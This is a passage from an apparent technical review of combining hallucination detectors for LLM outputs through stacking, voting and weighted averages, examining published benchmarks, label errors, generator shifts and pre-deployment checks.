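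*TRUE* also looked at 25,761 texts that the average classified correctly and at least one of the three detectors got wrong. In 85.2% of these, two detectors were right, so a majority vote would have worked as well. In another 14.6%, a vote would have failed because only one detector was right, but its score was far enough from the cut-off to outweigh the other two. The count leaves out texts that the average got wrong and one of the detectors got right, so it does not measure the net benefit.

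Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, learned the weights instead of fixing them. They combined the trained version of SummaC with a question-answering metric similar to Q². A small network condenses the answer scores into one number, and a linear layer weighs that number against the NLI score. On six datasets of summaries, with every method's threshold set on validation data, the balanced accuracies were:

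- 74.3% for the trained version of SummaC;
- 77.8% for the question-answering metric;
- 78.3% for the combination trained on synthetic errors;
- 79.5% for the combination trained on human-labelled validation data.

The labelled version gained 1.7 points over the better of its two parts. Compared with whichever part was better on each dataset, it gained 1.0 point on average and scored lower on two of the six datasets. The paper's significance test compares the combination with earlier metrics, so the lead over the question-answering metric could still be due to chance.

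The labelled combination was trained on human labels and the question-answering metric was not, so the labels alone might explain the gain. To test this, Fabbri and colleagues fine-tuned each part separately on the same labels, a control missing from most later work, and neither part improved. Training one combination on all the validation sets together didn't help, and they suggest that the best way to combine the scores depends on the dataset.

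### The SHROOM contest

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a contest in which 42 teams tried to detect hallucinations in translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions. Each output came with a reference text to check it against. Five people labelled each item, and the majority label was treated as correct. The contest had two tracks with 1,500 test items each. Teams knew which model had written each output in the "model-aware" track but not in the "model-agnostic" track.

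In *Halu-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mehta, Hoblitzell and colleagues (2024) combined ChatGPT, SelfCheckGPT and Vectara's fine-tuned classifier into a stack called MetaCheckGPT. They tried random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network as the meta-model and kept the one with the lowest error. MetaCheckGPT came first in the task's model-agnostic track, with an accuracy of 84.7%, and second in the other track, with 80.6% against the winner's 81.3%.

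MetaCheckGPT's gain over its best single detector can't be measured directly, because the team gives no test-set result for any of its three detectors alone. The detectors had accuracies of 60% to 70% in the team's first tests, 15 points or more below the stacked result, but that gap also reflects later improvements to the detectors, such as better prompts. Another entry provides a better comparison. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Vectara's classifier on the 1,000 labelled validation examples. This detector alone reached 77.8% in the model-agnostic track and 79.5% in the model-aware track. MetaCheckGPT was 6.9 points ahead in the first but only 1.1 points ahead in the second.

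Grigoriadou and colleagues also took a majority vote of their fine-tuned classifier, Vectara's original version of it, and a fine-tuned NLI model. The vote reached 78.0% and 79.9% accuracy on the two tracks. Compared with the best single model, it got three more items correct out of 1,500 on one track and six more on the other. One would expect a small gain, since two of the three models are versions of the same classifier and the NLI model was weaker, at 75.1% and 77.0%.

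Systems could do well without combining detectors, and combining them did not guarantee a good result. The runner-up in the model-agnostic track relied on fine-tuning and got only about 16 fewer items right than MetaCheckGPT. Maksimov, Konovalov and Glinskii (2024), in *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, built an ensemble of only NLI models, which came sixth in that track with 82.1%. An ensemble of several LLMs came last, with 46.1%.

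The contest also let each team submit up to 50 sets of predictions and ranked the team by its best one. Teams that submitted more tended to rank higher, with absolute correlations between 0.44 and 0.58. Mickus and colleagues point out that random variation between submissions could produce this pattern by itself.

They also argue that the top scores are consistent with guessing on the hardest items. The annotators split three to two on about 30% of the data. A detector that classified everything else correctly and guessed at random on these items would score 85%, almost exactly the winning result. But a detector that got 90% of the clear items and 73% of the disputed ones right would also score 85%, so we can't tell from the total which describes MetaCheckGPT. In either case, disputed labels bring the scores of good detectors closer together, so a real gain from stacking would seem smaller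 in SHROOM than on cleaner data.

### A tuned average for closed-book answers

Bouchard and Chauhan tested their tuned weighted average on six sets of 1,000 questions. They generated 15 extra answers per question and combined consistency scores, token probabilities and the verdicts of LLM judges. They conclude that the combination typically outperforms its individual components, which holds for most of the components but not for the best one. These are the F1 scores for answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, with correct answers as the positive class.

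| Questions | Best single score | Tuned average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (factual) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (named entities) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The tuned average beat the best single score once, tied with it twice and lost to it three times. By AUROC, it ranked first or second in four of the six comparisons. These comparisons slightly favour the single scores, because the table shows whichever one did best on the held-out questions. Even so, the results suggest a tie. The judges may have contributed little, since they could answer only "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". On SVAMP, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51.

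Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most of the detectors it combined did better on their own. That is surprising, because a logistic regression can put nearly all its weight on the best detector. The paper gives no details of the set-up. Logistic regression did well when the two researchers and a colleague later used it with a carefully tuned penalty on large weights, which suggests that the original set-up was at fault.

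### Thirty wins in 32 settings

That later study is the most thorough test of stacking for hallucination detection so far. Chauhan and colleagues used four LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets covering maths, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming, and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. They merged two programming datasets, which left eight datasets for each LLM, or 32 settings.

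For short answers, the meta-classifier used 19 scores, most of them based on token probabilities or on agreement between the answer and ten further samples. Two, a stated confidence and P(True), came from asking the LLM about its own answer. For the long paragraphs, it classified one claim at a time using eight scores. The researchers compared four ways of combining the scores: the tuned average, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. They repeated each experiment on 25 random splits, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

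The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings, but the gains varied a lot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Big-Math, a set of maths problems, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.882. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming, it rose from 0.87 to 0.89. If the scores were normally distributed and the detector were set to catch 80% of wrong answers, the share of correct answers it flagged would fall from 32% to 20% on Big-Math and from 23% to 19% on programming.

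Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score on the test data and rightly call this an optimistic baseline. But they also report the best of the four combiners in each setting, which favours stacking because a developer would have to choose a combiner without seeing the test results. The paper's full tables let us check how a single combiner performs across all 32 settings. The counts below use AUROCs rounded to two decimals, so "level" includes very small differences.

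| Combiner | Above the best single score | Level | Below | Average gain in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.023 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Tuned average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Boosted trees | 19 | 6 | 7 | 0.010 |

Choosing the best of the four each time gives an average gain of 0.026. The main result therefore holds under the stricter test, but the gain for logistic regression, the combiner the paper recommends, is a third smaller. The random forest did slightly better on average, mostly because of the maths and reading questions. Trees had no such advantage in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, the speech-recognition study, where logistic regression reached an F1 of 68.3%. That study combined only two detectors, so there may have been few conditional rules for a tree to learn.

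As in *TRUE*, much of the practical benefit comes from not having to choose a detector. On the 20 short-answer settings, the score that measures how strongly the answer and the samples entail each other has the highest average AUROC of any single score, 0.75. Picking the best score separately in each setting raises the average to 0.79, and combining the scores with logistic regression raises it to 0.81. The best score is hard to guess in advance. P(True) was the best score for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Big-Math, with an AUROC of 0.86, but reached only 0.68 for GPT-4o on the same problems.

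Combining detectors without labels did not solve this problem. CoCoA, one of the 19 inputs, is a fixed formula that multiplies an answer's average token probability by its embedding similarity to the samples. Its average AUROC over the short-answer settings was about the same as the entailment score's. For GPT-4o-mini on Big-Math, CoCoA scored 0.77, below the 0.79 of the token probability alone, because the similarity score was poor (0.62) and the formula could not give it less weight.

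The paper's confidence intervals, mostly ±0.01 or ±0.02, understate the uncertainty because they measure the variation between 25 splits of the same questions, which is smaller than the variation between different sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the HotpotQA questions right, so each test set contained only about 18 wrong answers, and a gain of 0.03 on that dataset could easily shrink or grow with new questions. The consistency of the gains across settings is stronger evidence than any single gain, although the settings are not independent because the four LLMs answered the same questions.

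Stacking also appeared to improve calibration. The best combination had the lowest ECE in 29 of the 32 settings, and its ECE was never above 0.06. This comparison is less fair than the one for AUROC, because the meta-classifiers used labels to learn probabilities, whereas the single scores were uncalibrated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the ECE was 0.18 for the entailment score, 0.08 for logistic regression, and 0.42 for the tuned average, which combines the scores but does not convert the result into a probability. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from calibration rather than from combining. Logistic regression on the best single score alone might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test it.

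### How many labels it takes

Chauhan and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 10% to 70% of each dataset, or 100 to 700 labelled examples for short answers. The tuned average levelled off at 100 to 200 examples. Logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300 on short answers and up to 500 on OpenR1-Math, though the paper's summary gives 100 to 200 for logistic regression. The random forest and boosted trees needed about 300 to 500.

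Bakman and colleagues (2025) found similar gains from combining methods for estimating an LLM's uncertainty. According to Chauhan and colleagues, linear combinations in that work beat the best individual method with as few as 100 labelled examples, while a single decision tree was generally uncompetitive. Chauhan and colleagues got better results from trees, probably because they used random forests and boosting, which average out much of the instability of a single tree.

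These counts can be misleading when one class is rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94% of the Big-Math problems correctly, so 100 of its labelled answers would include about six errors, which is very few for learning how to weigh 19 scores. GPT-4o got 60% of the same problems wrong, so 100 of its answers would include about 60. A developer should therefore count labelled hallucinations as well as labelled texts.

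For long answers, the counts refer to whole responses. The smallest training set for the mushroom paragraphs had about eight responses, but each contained around 32 claims, so someone had to check roughly 270 claims. More data did not always help. On the river paragraphs, the AUROC of boosted trees for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.675 with 20% of the data to 0.669 with 70%.

Chauhan and colleagues argue that stacking needs almost no extra labelling, because finding the best single score also takes labels. This is a good argument, and it is the reason for using the best single detector as the baseline. But stacking takes more computation to run. P(True) needs one extra call to the LLM, while the full set of scores for a short answer also needs ten extra samples and many comparisons between them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, P(True) alone has an AUROC of 0.86, and combining all the scores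 raises it to 0.90.

### Where the gain comes from

Chauhan and colleagues also tested the meta-classifier with only some of the scores. One version used only token probabilities from the original answer, and another used only scores that need no token probabilities, which here are mainly the consistency scores. The table gives averages over the 20 short-answer settings, calculated from the paper's results for each setting.

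| Scores available | Best single score | Best combination | Settings in which combining helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities only | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining token-probability scores gained very little. All six summarize the same probabilities, for example by taking the mean, the minimum or the gap between the two most likely tokens, so they tend to misjudge the same answers. The text-only scores compare the samples in more varied ways, by exact match, entailment, embedding similarity and clustering, and combining them gained four times as much.

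The paper concludes that text-only combinations are "nearly as effective" as full ones. Its results support a weaker claim, that the text-only combination beat the best single text-only score in 19 of 20 settings. Dropping the other scores lowered the best combination's average AUROC from 0.819 to 0.787. This cancels the gain from stacking, since the text-only combination did about as well on average as the best single score from the full set and scored lower in nine of the 20 settings.

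The largest drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, from 0.902 to 0.785. The full set included P(True), which needs token probabilities and was by far the best single score on that dataset. The remaining text-only scores, seven measures of consistency and a stated confidence, did not make up for its loss.

Some rows of these results are inconsistent with each other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, but the best score overall has only 0.818. That should be impossible if both come from the same answers, because the full set contains every text-only score. The text-only combination also beats the full one there, 0.857 to 0.822. A few other rows have smaller mismatches. The experiments may have used slightly different sets of answers. If so, comparisons within a row of the table above are safer than comparisons between rows.

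### Moving to a related dataset

A developer may have labels for one kind of question but want to detect hallucinations on another. Chauhan and colleagues tested whether a combination trained on one dataset works on another in the same domain, for example by training on Big-Math and testing on OpenR1-Math. The transferred combination beat the best single score for the new dataset in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the new dataset itself, and in 13 settings it was no lower.

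Fabbri and colleagues failed when they tried to train one combination for all their datasets, so this result is better than their attempt would suggest. The test is also strict in one respect, because finding the best single score for the new dataset requires labels from that dataset, while the transferred combination can be used without them. But the researchers again used the new dataset's results to pick the best of the four combiners. A developer without those labels would not know which one to pick.

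A high AUROC on the new dataset also does not mean that the probabilities or the threshold still work. GPT-4o got 7% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and 73% of the SimpleQA questions. If the datasets differed only in the share of wrong answers, the predicted odds that an answer is wrong would have to be multiplied by about 36 when moving from HotpotQA to SimpleQA. An answer with a predicted probability of 0.10 of being wrong would then have an actual probability of 0.80. The transfer results report only AUROC, which does not measure this kind of error.

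The two datasets in each pair are also similar. The programming problems all require Python, and the questions about rivers and mushrooms use the same template. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from maths to factual questions, or from one LLM's answers to another's. Transfer between LLMs would matter whenever a company replaces its LLM. In their results, token probabilities were useful for detecting GPT-4o's errors on SimpleQA, with AUROCs above 0.80, but almost useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, at 0.54. A meta-classifier trained on GPT-4o's answers would probably give token probabilities too much weight on Gemini's.

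### All four kinds together

No published experiment seems to have stacked an NLI model, an embedding score, a fine-tuned classifier and an LLM judge on grounded text and compared the result with the best of the four. MetaCheckGPT comes closest to this mix of detectors but doesn't compare the stack with its best member. HALT-RAG's ablation covers only NLI models and simple text features. Chauhan and colleagues make this comparison, but on closed-book answers, and their only judge is the LLM that wrote the answer. A strong outside judge could have raised the single-detector baseline, especially on the confident, repeated errors that DECK calls Entrenched.

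The gains in *TRUE* and *QAFactEval* may not carry over to current detectors either. The three detectors in *TRUE* were almost equally good, which is the best case for combining. Today, a developer is more likely to have one strong judge and several weaker detectors. The normal model gives a rough estimate of the difference. Two detectors with AUROCs of 0.815 and a correlation of 0.5 reach 0.85 together, a gain of 0.035. If a judge with an AUROC of 0.90 replaces one of them, the pair reaches 0.906, only 0.006 better than the judge alone. With a correlation of 0.2, the same pair would reach 0.925.

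## Where stacking adds nothing or does harm

Stacking can fail to improve on the best single detector, or even do worse, because the meta-classifier learns its weights from a limited number of labelled texts. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the texts may differ from the ones the system checks later. With perfect weights, the meta-classifier would never do worse than its best detector, because it could ignore the others.

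### Inputs that read the same hidden states

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report some of the clearest losses. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and stacked four of their own with a logistic regression. All four use the hidden states of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, from the same upper layers:

- a perturbation score, which learns from deliberately corrupted answers;
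- a prediction of semantic entropy;
- DRIFT, which learns from labelled examples how the states change between layers;
- answer expectation, which compares the states just before and just after the answer.

| Dataset | Single score used as the baseline | Best of the four inputs | Stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.698 |
| RAGTruth | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.509 |
| HaluBench | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.956 |

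In the paper's comparison, the stack lost 0.031 AUROC on TruthfulQA and 0.062 on RAGTruth but gained 0.041 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. The HaluBench gain is relative to DRIFT, but answer expectation alone reached 0.966, so the stack did slightly worse than its best input on HaluBench too.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that combining weak scores amplifies noise. This is plausible for RAGTruth, where all four inputs had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.57 and so carried almost no information to combine. The size of the losses is harder to explain. Under the normal model, learning four weights from TruthfulQA's 1,300 or so training examples should lower AUROC by only about 0.002, even if three of the inputs are useless. With RAGTruth's 400 training examples, the loss would be about 0.02. Chance could account for much of the rest on RAGTruth, since an AUROC measured on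 500 texts has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance is a less likely explanation on TruthfulQA, which is three times as large.

On legal questions, answer expectation scored 0.97 on its own, but the stack scored 0.51. This suggests a fault in the set-up, because a logistic regression that receives such a good input should come close to matching it. The stack may not have received the same scores.

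In the experiment on TruthfulQA, the best single method was already near its peak with 130 labelled examples, while the stack needed about 326 to match it and never did better. But the experiment is weak evidence about combining an NLI model, an embedding score and a judge, because all four methods it combined process one model's hidden states.

The paper also describes 0.57 as the ceiling for detection on RAGTruth. That figure can only apply to the methods it tested, and the paper itself reports 0.78 for a score based on how much the activations vary between samples. Detectors that read the text do far better on the same dataset. *SIRIN* reported AUROCs above 0.91 for a fine-tuned LLM with 4 billion parameters, and Rathmayr and colleagues' weighted average reached 0.924. One of the two scores in that average came from hidden states, so hidden states can be informative on RAGTruth.

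### One detector that is already better

If one detector is much better than the others, a majority vote can perform worse than that detector alone. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* tested this on 800 answers from real conversations, 251 of which contained hallucinations. The best of its six judges was Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. None of the three majority votes the researchers tried had a higher F1 than Qwen3 32B. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

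| Detector | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B alone | 162 | 94 | 63.9% |
| Vote of Qwen3 and two others | 165 | 110 | 62.7% |
| Vote of Qwen3 and four others | 145 | 96 | 58.9% |

The three-judge vote scored so close to Qwen3 that the difference could be chance. The five-judge vote did clearly worse, probably because three of the four added judges had F1 scores of only 51% or 52% and each counted as much as Qwen3. A trained meta-classifier could have given the weak judges less weight, so the study is evidence against voting rather than against stacking. Showing Qwen3 the previous exchange in the conversation raised its F1 to 64.3%, more than any vote achieved, without running any other judges.

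In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) trained a classifier on several scores. They entered SciHal 2025, a contest in which systems had to decide whether scientific abstracts entail a claim, contradict it or do neither. Their results are given as weighted F1, the average of the three classes' F1 scores weighted by how common each class is.

| System | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- |
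| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the contest's data | 0.58 |
| Boosted trees on embedding similarity and NLI probabilities | 0.34 |
| The same, with embeddings from a fine-tuned SciBERT | 0.51 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned, used alone | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B as a judge, with examples in the prompt | 0.45 |

In this comparison, the same few thousand labels were more useful for fine-tuning an encoder than for learning how to weigh general-purpose scores. The result doesn't show that adding scores to the best detector does harm, because the boosted trees received no scores from the fine-tuned DeBERTa. Their NLI probabilities came from a DeBERTa model that had not trained on the contest's data. SciBERT, a text encoder trained on scientific papers, did much worse alone than the combination. A fairer test of stacking would add the fine-tuned DeBERTa's out-of-fold probabilities to the trees' inputs.

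### Benchmarks with easy cues

A stack can seem to work because a benchmark contains cues that have little to do with the source. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a control to look for such cues. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight (a scheme called TF-IDF), and computes

cos(TF-IDF of the hallucinated answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer).

They report an AUROC of 0.98 for this control on HaluEval, and infer that other methods with similar scores are detecting differences in wording.

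The control needs the reference answer, which no detector has in real use. The formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, while an AUROC requires a score for each answer. If the control compares every answer with the reference, a correct answer scores 1 because it is compared with itself. The 0.98 would then show only that the right and wrong answers use different words, as most pairs of different answers do, and not that the wording of a single answer reveals whether it is correct.

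The paper adds that HaluEval places the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt, but the experimenter chooses whether to do this. *CHORD* (2026), which presents another detector, describes the two answers as separate fields and uses them only for grading. The model reads HaluEval's passage and question and writes a new answer.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a similar test, which is better evidence than their control. When they replaced HaluEval's stored answers with newly generated ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Easy cues probably account for part of this drop, but the new answers may also contain subtler errors than the ones ChatGPT wrote on request.

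Answer length can help detect hallucinations without a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in three question sets and in HaluEval. For Mistral 7B, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for a score based on token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, length did less well, at 0.671, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for the token-probability score. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which uses 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

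A long answer contains more claims that could be wrong, so length can be a sign of risk. But the relationship can change with the prompt or the model, and a meta-classifier that relies on length may wrongly appear to have learned to check facts. *HalluCXR* (2026), which studies AI descriptions of chest X-rays, reports an AUROC of 0.858 for a logistic regression on length and three other inputs. For length alone, it reports 0.843 with logistic regression and 0.782 without a model. These two figures should match, because a one-input logistic regression shouldn't change the ranking. The other inputs added 0.015 if 0.843 is the right baseline, or 0.076 if 0.782 is.

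### Two results for HALT-RAG on HaluEval

*HALT-RAG* reports an F1 of 0.979 on HaluEval's questions, which would be one of the best results for a meta-classifier. Sinha built a "HALT-RAG style" detector, tested it on HaluEval and found that it wrongly flagged more than half of the supported answers.

| | HALT-RAG | Sinha's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLI models | RoBERTa and DeBERTa | DeBERTa and BART |
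| Other inputs | Lengths, length ratio and word overlap | None described |
| Weights | Learned from labelled texts of both kinds | No training described |
| Hallucinations caught | 97% | 93% |
| Supported texts wrongly flagged | 1.6% | 57% (95% interval 46% to 68%) |

The thresholds can't explain the gap, because HALT-RAG caught more hallucinations and still had far fewer false alarms.

The two papers may have used different parts of HaluEval. Sinha doesn't say which part was used, but mentions "correct answers", which suggests the question set. HALT-RAG is much weaker on HaluEval's summaries. Under the normal model, its published results for summaries imply that if it caught 93% of the hallucinations, it would wrongly flag about 52% of the supported summaries. That is close to Sinha's 57%, so the results hardly conflict if Sinha's test used summaries.

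If both used questions, training is one likely reason for the difference. Sinha's method sets its threshold from hallucinations only. This matters if many correct answers are bare names or dates, because an NLI model may give such fragments a low entailment probability. A trained classifier could learn that low scores are normal for correct answers of this kind.

Length and phrasing probably also contribute to HALT-RAG's 0.979. HALT-RAG receives the lengths directly, and HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer. On summaries, removing the length and overlap features lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, but *HALT-RAG* gives no such ablation for questions, where the length difference could matter much more. Chen and colleagues' classifier probably owed its near-perfect score on HaluEval to the style of the wrong answers, and HALT-RAG may have benefited similarly. Neither paper reports a classifier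 trained on length alone, which would help show how much length contributes, so for now the 0.979 is weak evidence that HALT-RAG can check an answer against its source.

### Disputed labels

A meta-classifier learns to predict its training labels, including the wrong ones. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, and two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree.

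| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries in the dataset | 235 | 1,600 |
| Cases without full agreement | 41 | 242 |
| Cases reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Both LLMs opposed the label | 21 | 63 |
| Reviewers sided with both LLMs | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |

The reviewers accepted the LLMs' labels most often when both models had flagged a hallucination that the original annotators had not marked, agreeing with 43 of 44 such findings across the two datasets. They accepted only 4 of the 22 labels where GPT-5 Mini alone differed from the original annotation. They changed 22 labels in QAGS-C, or 9% of the dataset, which raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%.

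The true error rate could be lower, because the two reviewers helped write the paper and saw the LLMs' reasons before deciding, which may have persuaded them. When the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included the two LLMs decided the label. The true rate could also be higher, because nobody reviewed the summaries on which both LLMs and the original label agreed, so any errors that all three shared remain in the data.

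The effect of label errors on a meta-classifier depends on which labels are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a text with a true hallucination probability of 0.95 gets a learned probability of about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The ranking of the texts stays the same, so random errors mainly harm calibration.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. Suppose an LLM judge flags 100 texts that the other detectors pass, and 80 of them are hallucinations. The annotators noticed only 30 of the 80, because the rest are subtle. In the labels, the hallucination rate for this pattern of scores is then 30%, so the meta-classifier learns to pass such texts. It misses all 80 hallucinations, yet on a test set labeled by the same annotators, 70 of its 100 decisions would count as correct. The stack would also seem to beat the judge, because it has learned to make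 the same mistakes as the annotators.

When an LLM labels the training data, the meta-classifier may give too much weight to a judge from the same model family, because the labels and the judge share mistakes.

Using more annotators doesn't necessarily remove uncertainty about the labels. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, three trained annotators labelled the same 200 conversations. Scoring one annotator against another gave an average F1 of 0.74, not far above the best judge's 0.64. A developer can reduce the problem by having people recheck the disputed labels and a random sample of undisputed ones without seeing any detector's verdict.

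### A new generator or a new kind of text

Suppose a company trains a meta-classifier on answers from an old LLM that often goes off topic when it hallucinates. Embedding similarity and an LLM judge detect these errors equally well and independently, so the meta-classifier gives them equal weights. The company then switches to a better LLM that stays on topic but sometimes gets a date wrong. Embedding similarity can't detect wrong dates, and the judge detects them slightly less well than it detected the old errors. The AUROCs below assume normally distributed scores.

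| Detector | Old LLM's answers | New LLM's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding similarity | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| LLM judge | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Both, with the original equal weights | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The stack was the best detector for the old LLM, but it is now worse than the judge alone because half of its score is noise. At the same threshold, it now catches 50% of hallucinations, down from 90%, while the false positive rate stays at 20%.

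The failure is also easy to miss. If the hallucination rate stays at 20% after the switch, the share of flagged answers still falls from 34% to 26%, and the company could conclude that the new LLM hallucinates less.

*The Detectability Gap* shows how much a detector's usefulness can depend on the generator. It tested four LLMs, asked each question three times, and split the hallucinations into those where most samples gave the same wrong answer and those where the answers varied. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. When asked to name Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, the model LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times, while another model, Dream, gave three different wrong answers.

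A score based on agreement between samples hardly detects errors that a model repeats across samples, partly by definition, as with DECK's categories. On TriviaQA, 30% of Dream's hallucinations and 77% of LLaDA's were repeated errors. Weighting the paper's results by these shares gives the agreement score an AUROC of about 0.77 for Dream and 0.61 for LLaDA. A meta-classifier trained on Dream's answers would therefore give agreement too much weight if LLaDA replaced Dream.

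The difference comes largely from the models, not the questions. On the 347 questions that both got wrong, LLaDA repeated one wrong answer 248 times and Dream 84 times.

Dream and LLaDA may be an extreme case. Both are diffusion models, which fill in the words of an answer over several passes instead of writing them in order. The two conventional LLMs in the study were more alike, and the same calculation gives AUROCs of about 0.62 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B. The shares of repeated errors also depend on how strictly the researchers match answers. When they required answers to entail each other, LLaDA's share on TriviaQA fell from 77% to 44%, still higher than Dream's.

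A change in the texts can do similar damage even if the generator stays the same. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 detectors on LLMs' internal states and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They scored each detector by removing the answers it rated most suspicious first and tracking the quality of those that remained. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

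One detector is trained to combine a hidden-state score with the probability of the whole answer. The table compares it with the answer probability alone, which needs no training, on short answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Trained combination | Answer probability alone | Back-off method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
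| One other dataset, same task | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Training raised the score by 0.03 on familiar data but lowered it by up to 0.52 on unfamiliar data. The combination still had the answer probability as an input, but its learned weights no longer used it well. The same combination was more robust with Gemma 2 9B, where its score fell from 0.64 to 0.41 after training on one other dataset for the same task.

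The back-off method in the last column is Stacey and colleagues' remedy. It estimates how far each answer's hidden states lie from the training data, and relies more on the answer probability when they are further away. This works only if the untrained score it backs off to is good. On long answers, the answer probability did no better than chance, and neither did the back-off method when the training data came from elsewhere. The method also ranks answers across a whole test set, so an application that handles one answer at a time would have to rank each answer against a stored sample.

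A meta-classifier with four scores may be less fragile than detectors trained on hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers and so offer many more ways to overfit. Even detectors based on internal signals sometimes transfer well. *HaluNet* (2025) lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC with Llama 3 8B when it was trained on a different set of questions, and Chauhan and colleagues' stacks usually transferred well to related datasets. But each of these tests used the same LLM for training and testing, so they do not show how well the detectors transfer to a different LLM.

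### Checks before deployment

The developer should compare the stack with the best single detector, chosen on validation data and calibrated with a one-input logistic regression. The test data must not have been used to develop either one, and there must be enough of it to detect a realistic gain. With 100 hallucinations and 400 supported texts, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.025. The standard error of the difference between two detectors is smaller because both score the same texts, but it is still about 0.016 if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. A gain of 0.02 would be only slightly larger than that.

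**A plain average.** The developer can convert each detector's score to a probability and average the log-odds with equal weights. If the stack does no better than this average, the average is the safer choice because it has no learned weights that could be wrong for new texts. The average should include only detectors that work reasonably well on their own, since a poor one would count as much as the rest.

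**A length-only baseline.** A logistic regression on the number of words takes minutes to fit. If it performs nearly as well as the stack, the developer should compare hallucinated and supported texts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this by splitting outputs into four equal groups by length. Length was informative, since 45% of outputs in the shortest group were hallucinated and 70% in the longest. But the paper's main detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 within every group, so length could not explain its performance. A stack whose AUROC falls to near 0.5 within the groups has learned little apart from length.

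**A new generator.** Labelled data often includes answers from several LLMs. The developer can hold out every answer from one LLM, train the detectors and the meta-classifier on the rest, test on the held-out answers, and repeat this for each LLM. RAGTruth has responses from six models, so it allows six such tests. The developer should hold out the newest or strongest model first, because it is probably most like the next one the system will face. Each test should again compare the stack with the best single detector, and should measure recall and the false positive rate at the original threshold as well as AUROC.

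When the real replacement arrives, the developer needs to label a new sample of its answers. The sample should include answers that the detection system passed, because reviewing only flagged answers cannot reveal hallucinations that the system no longer catches.
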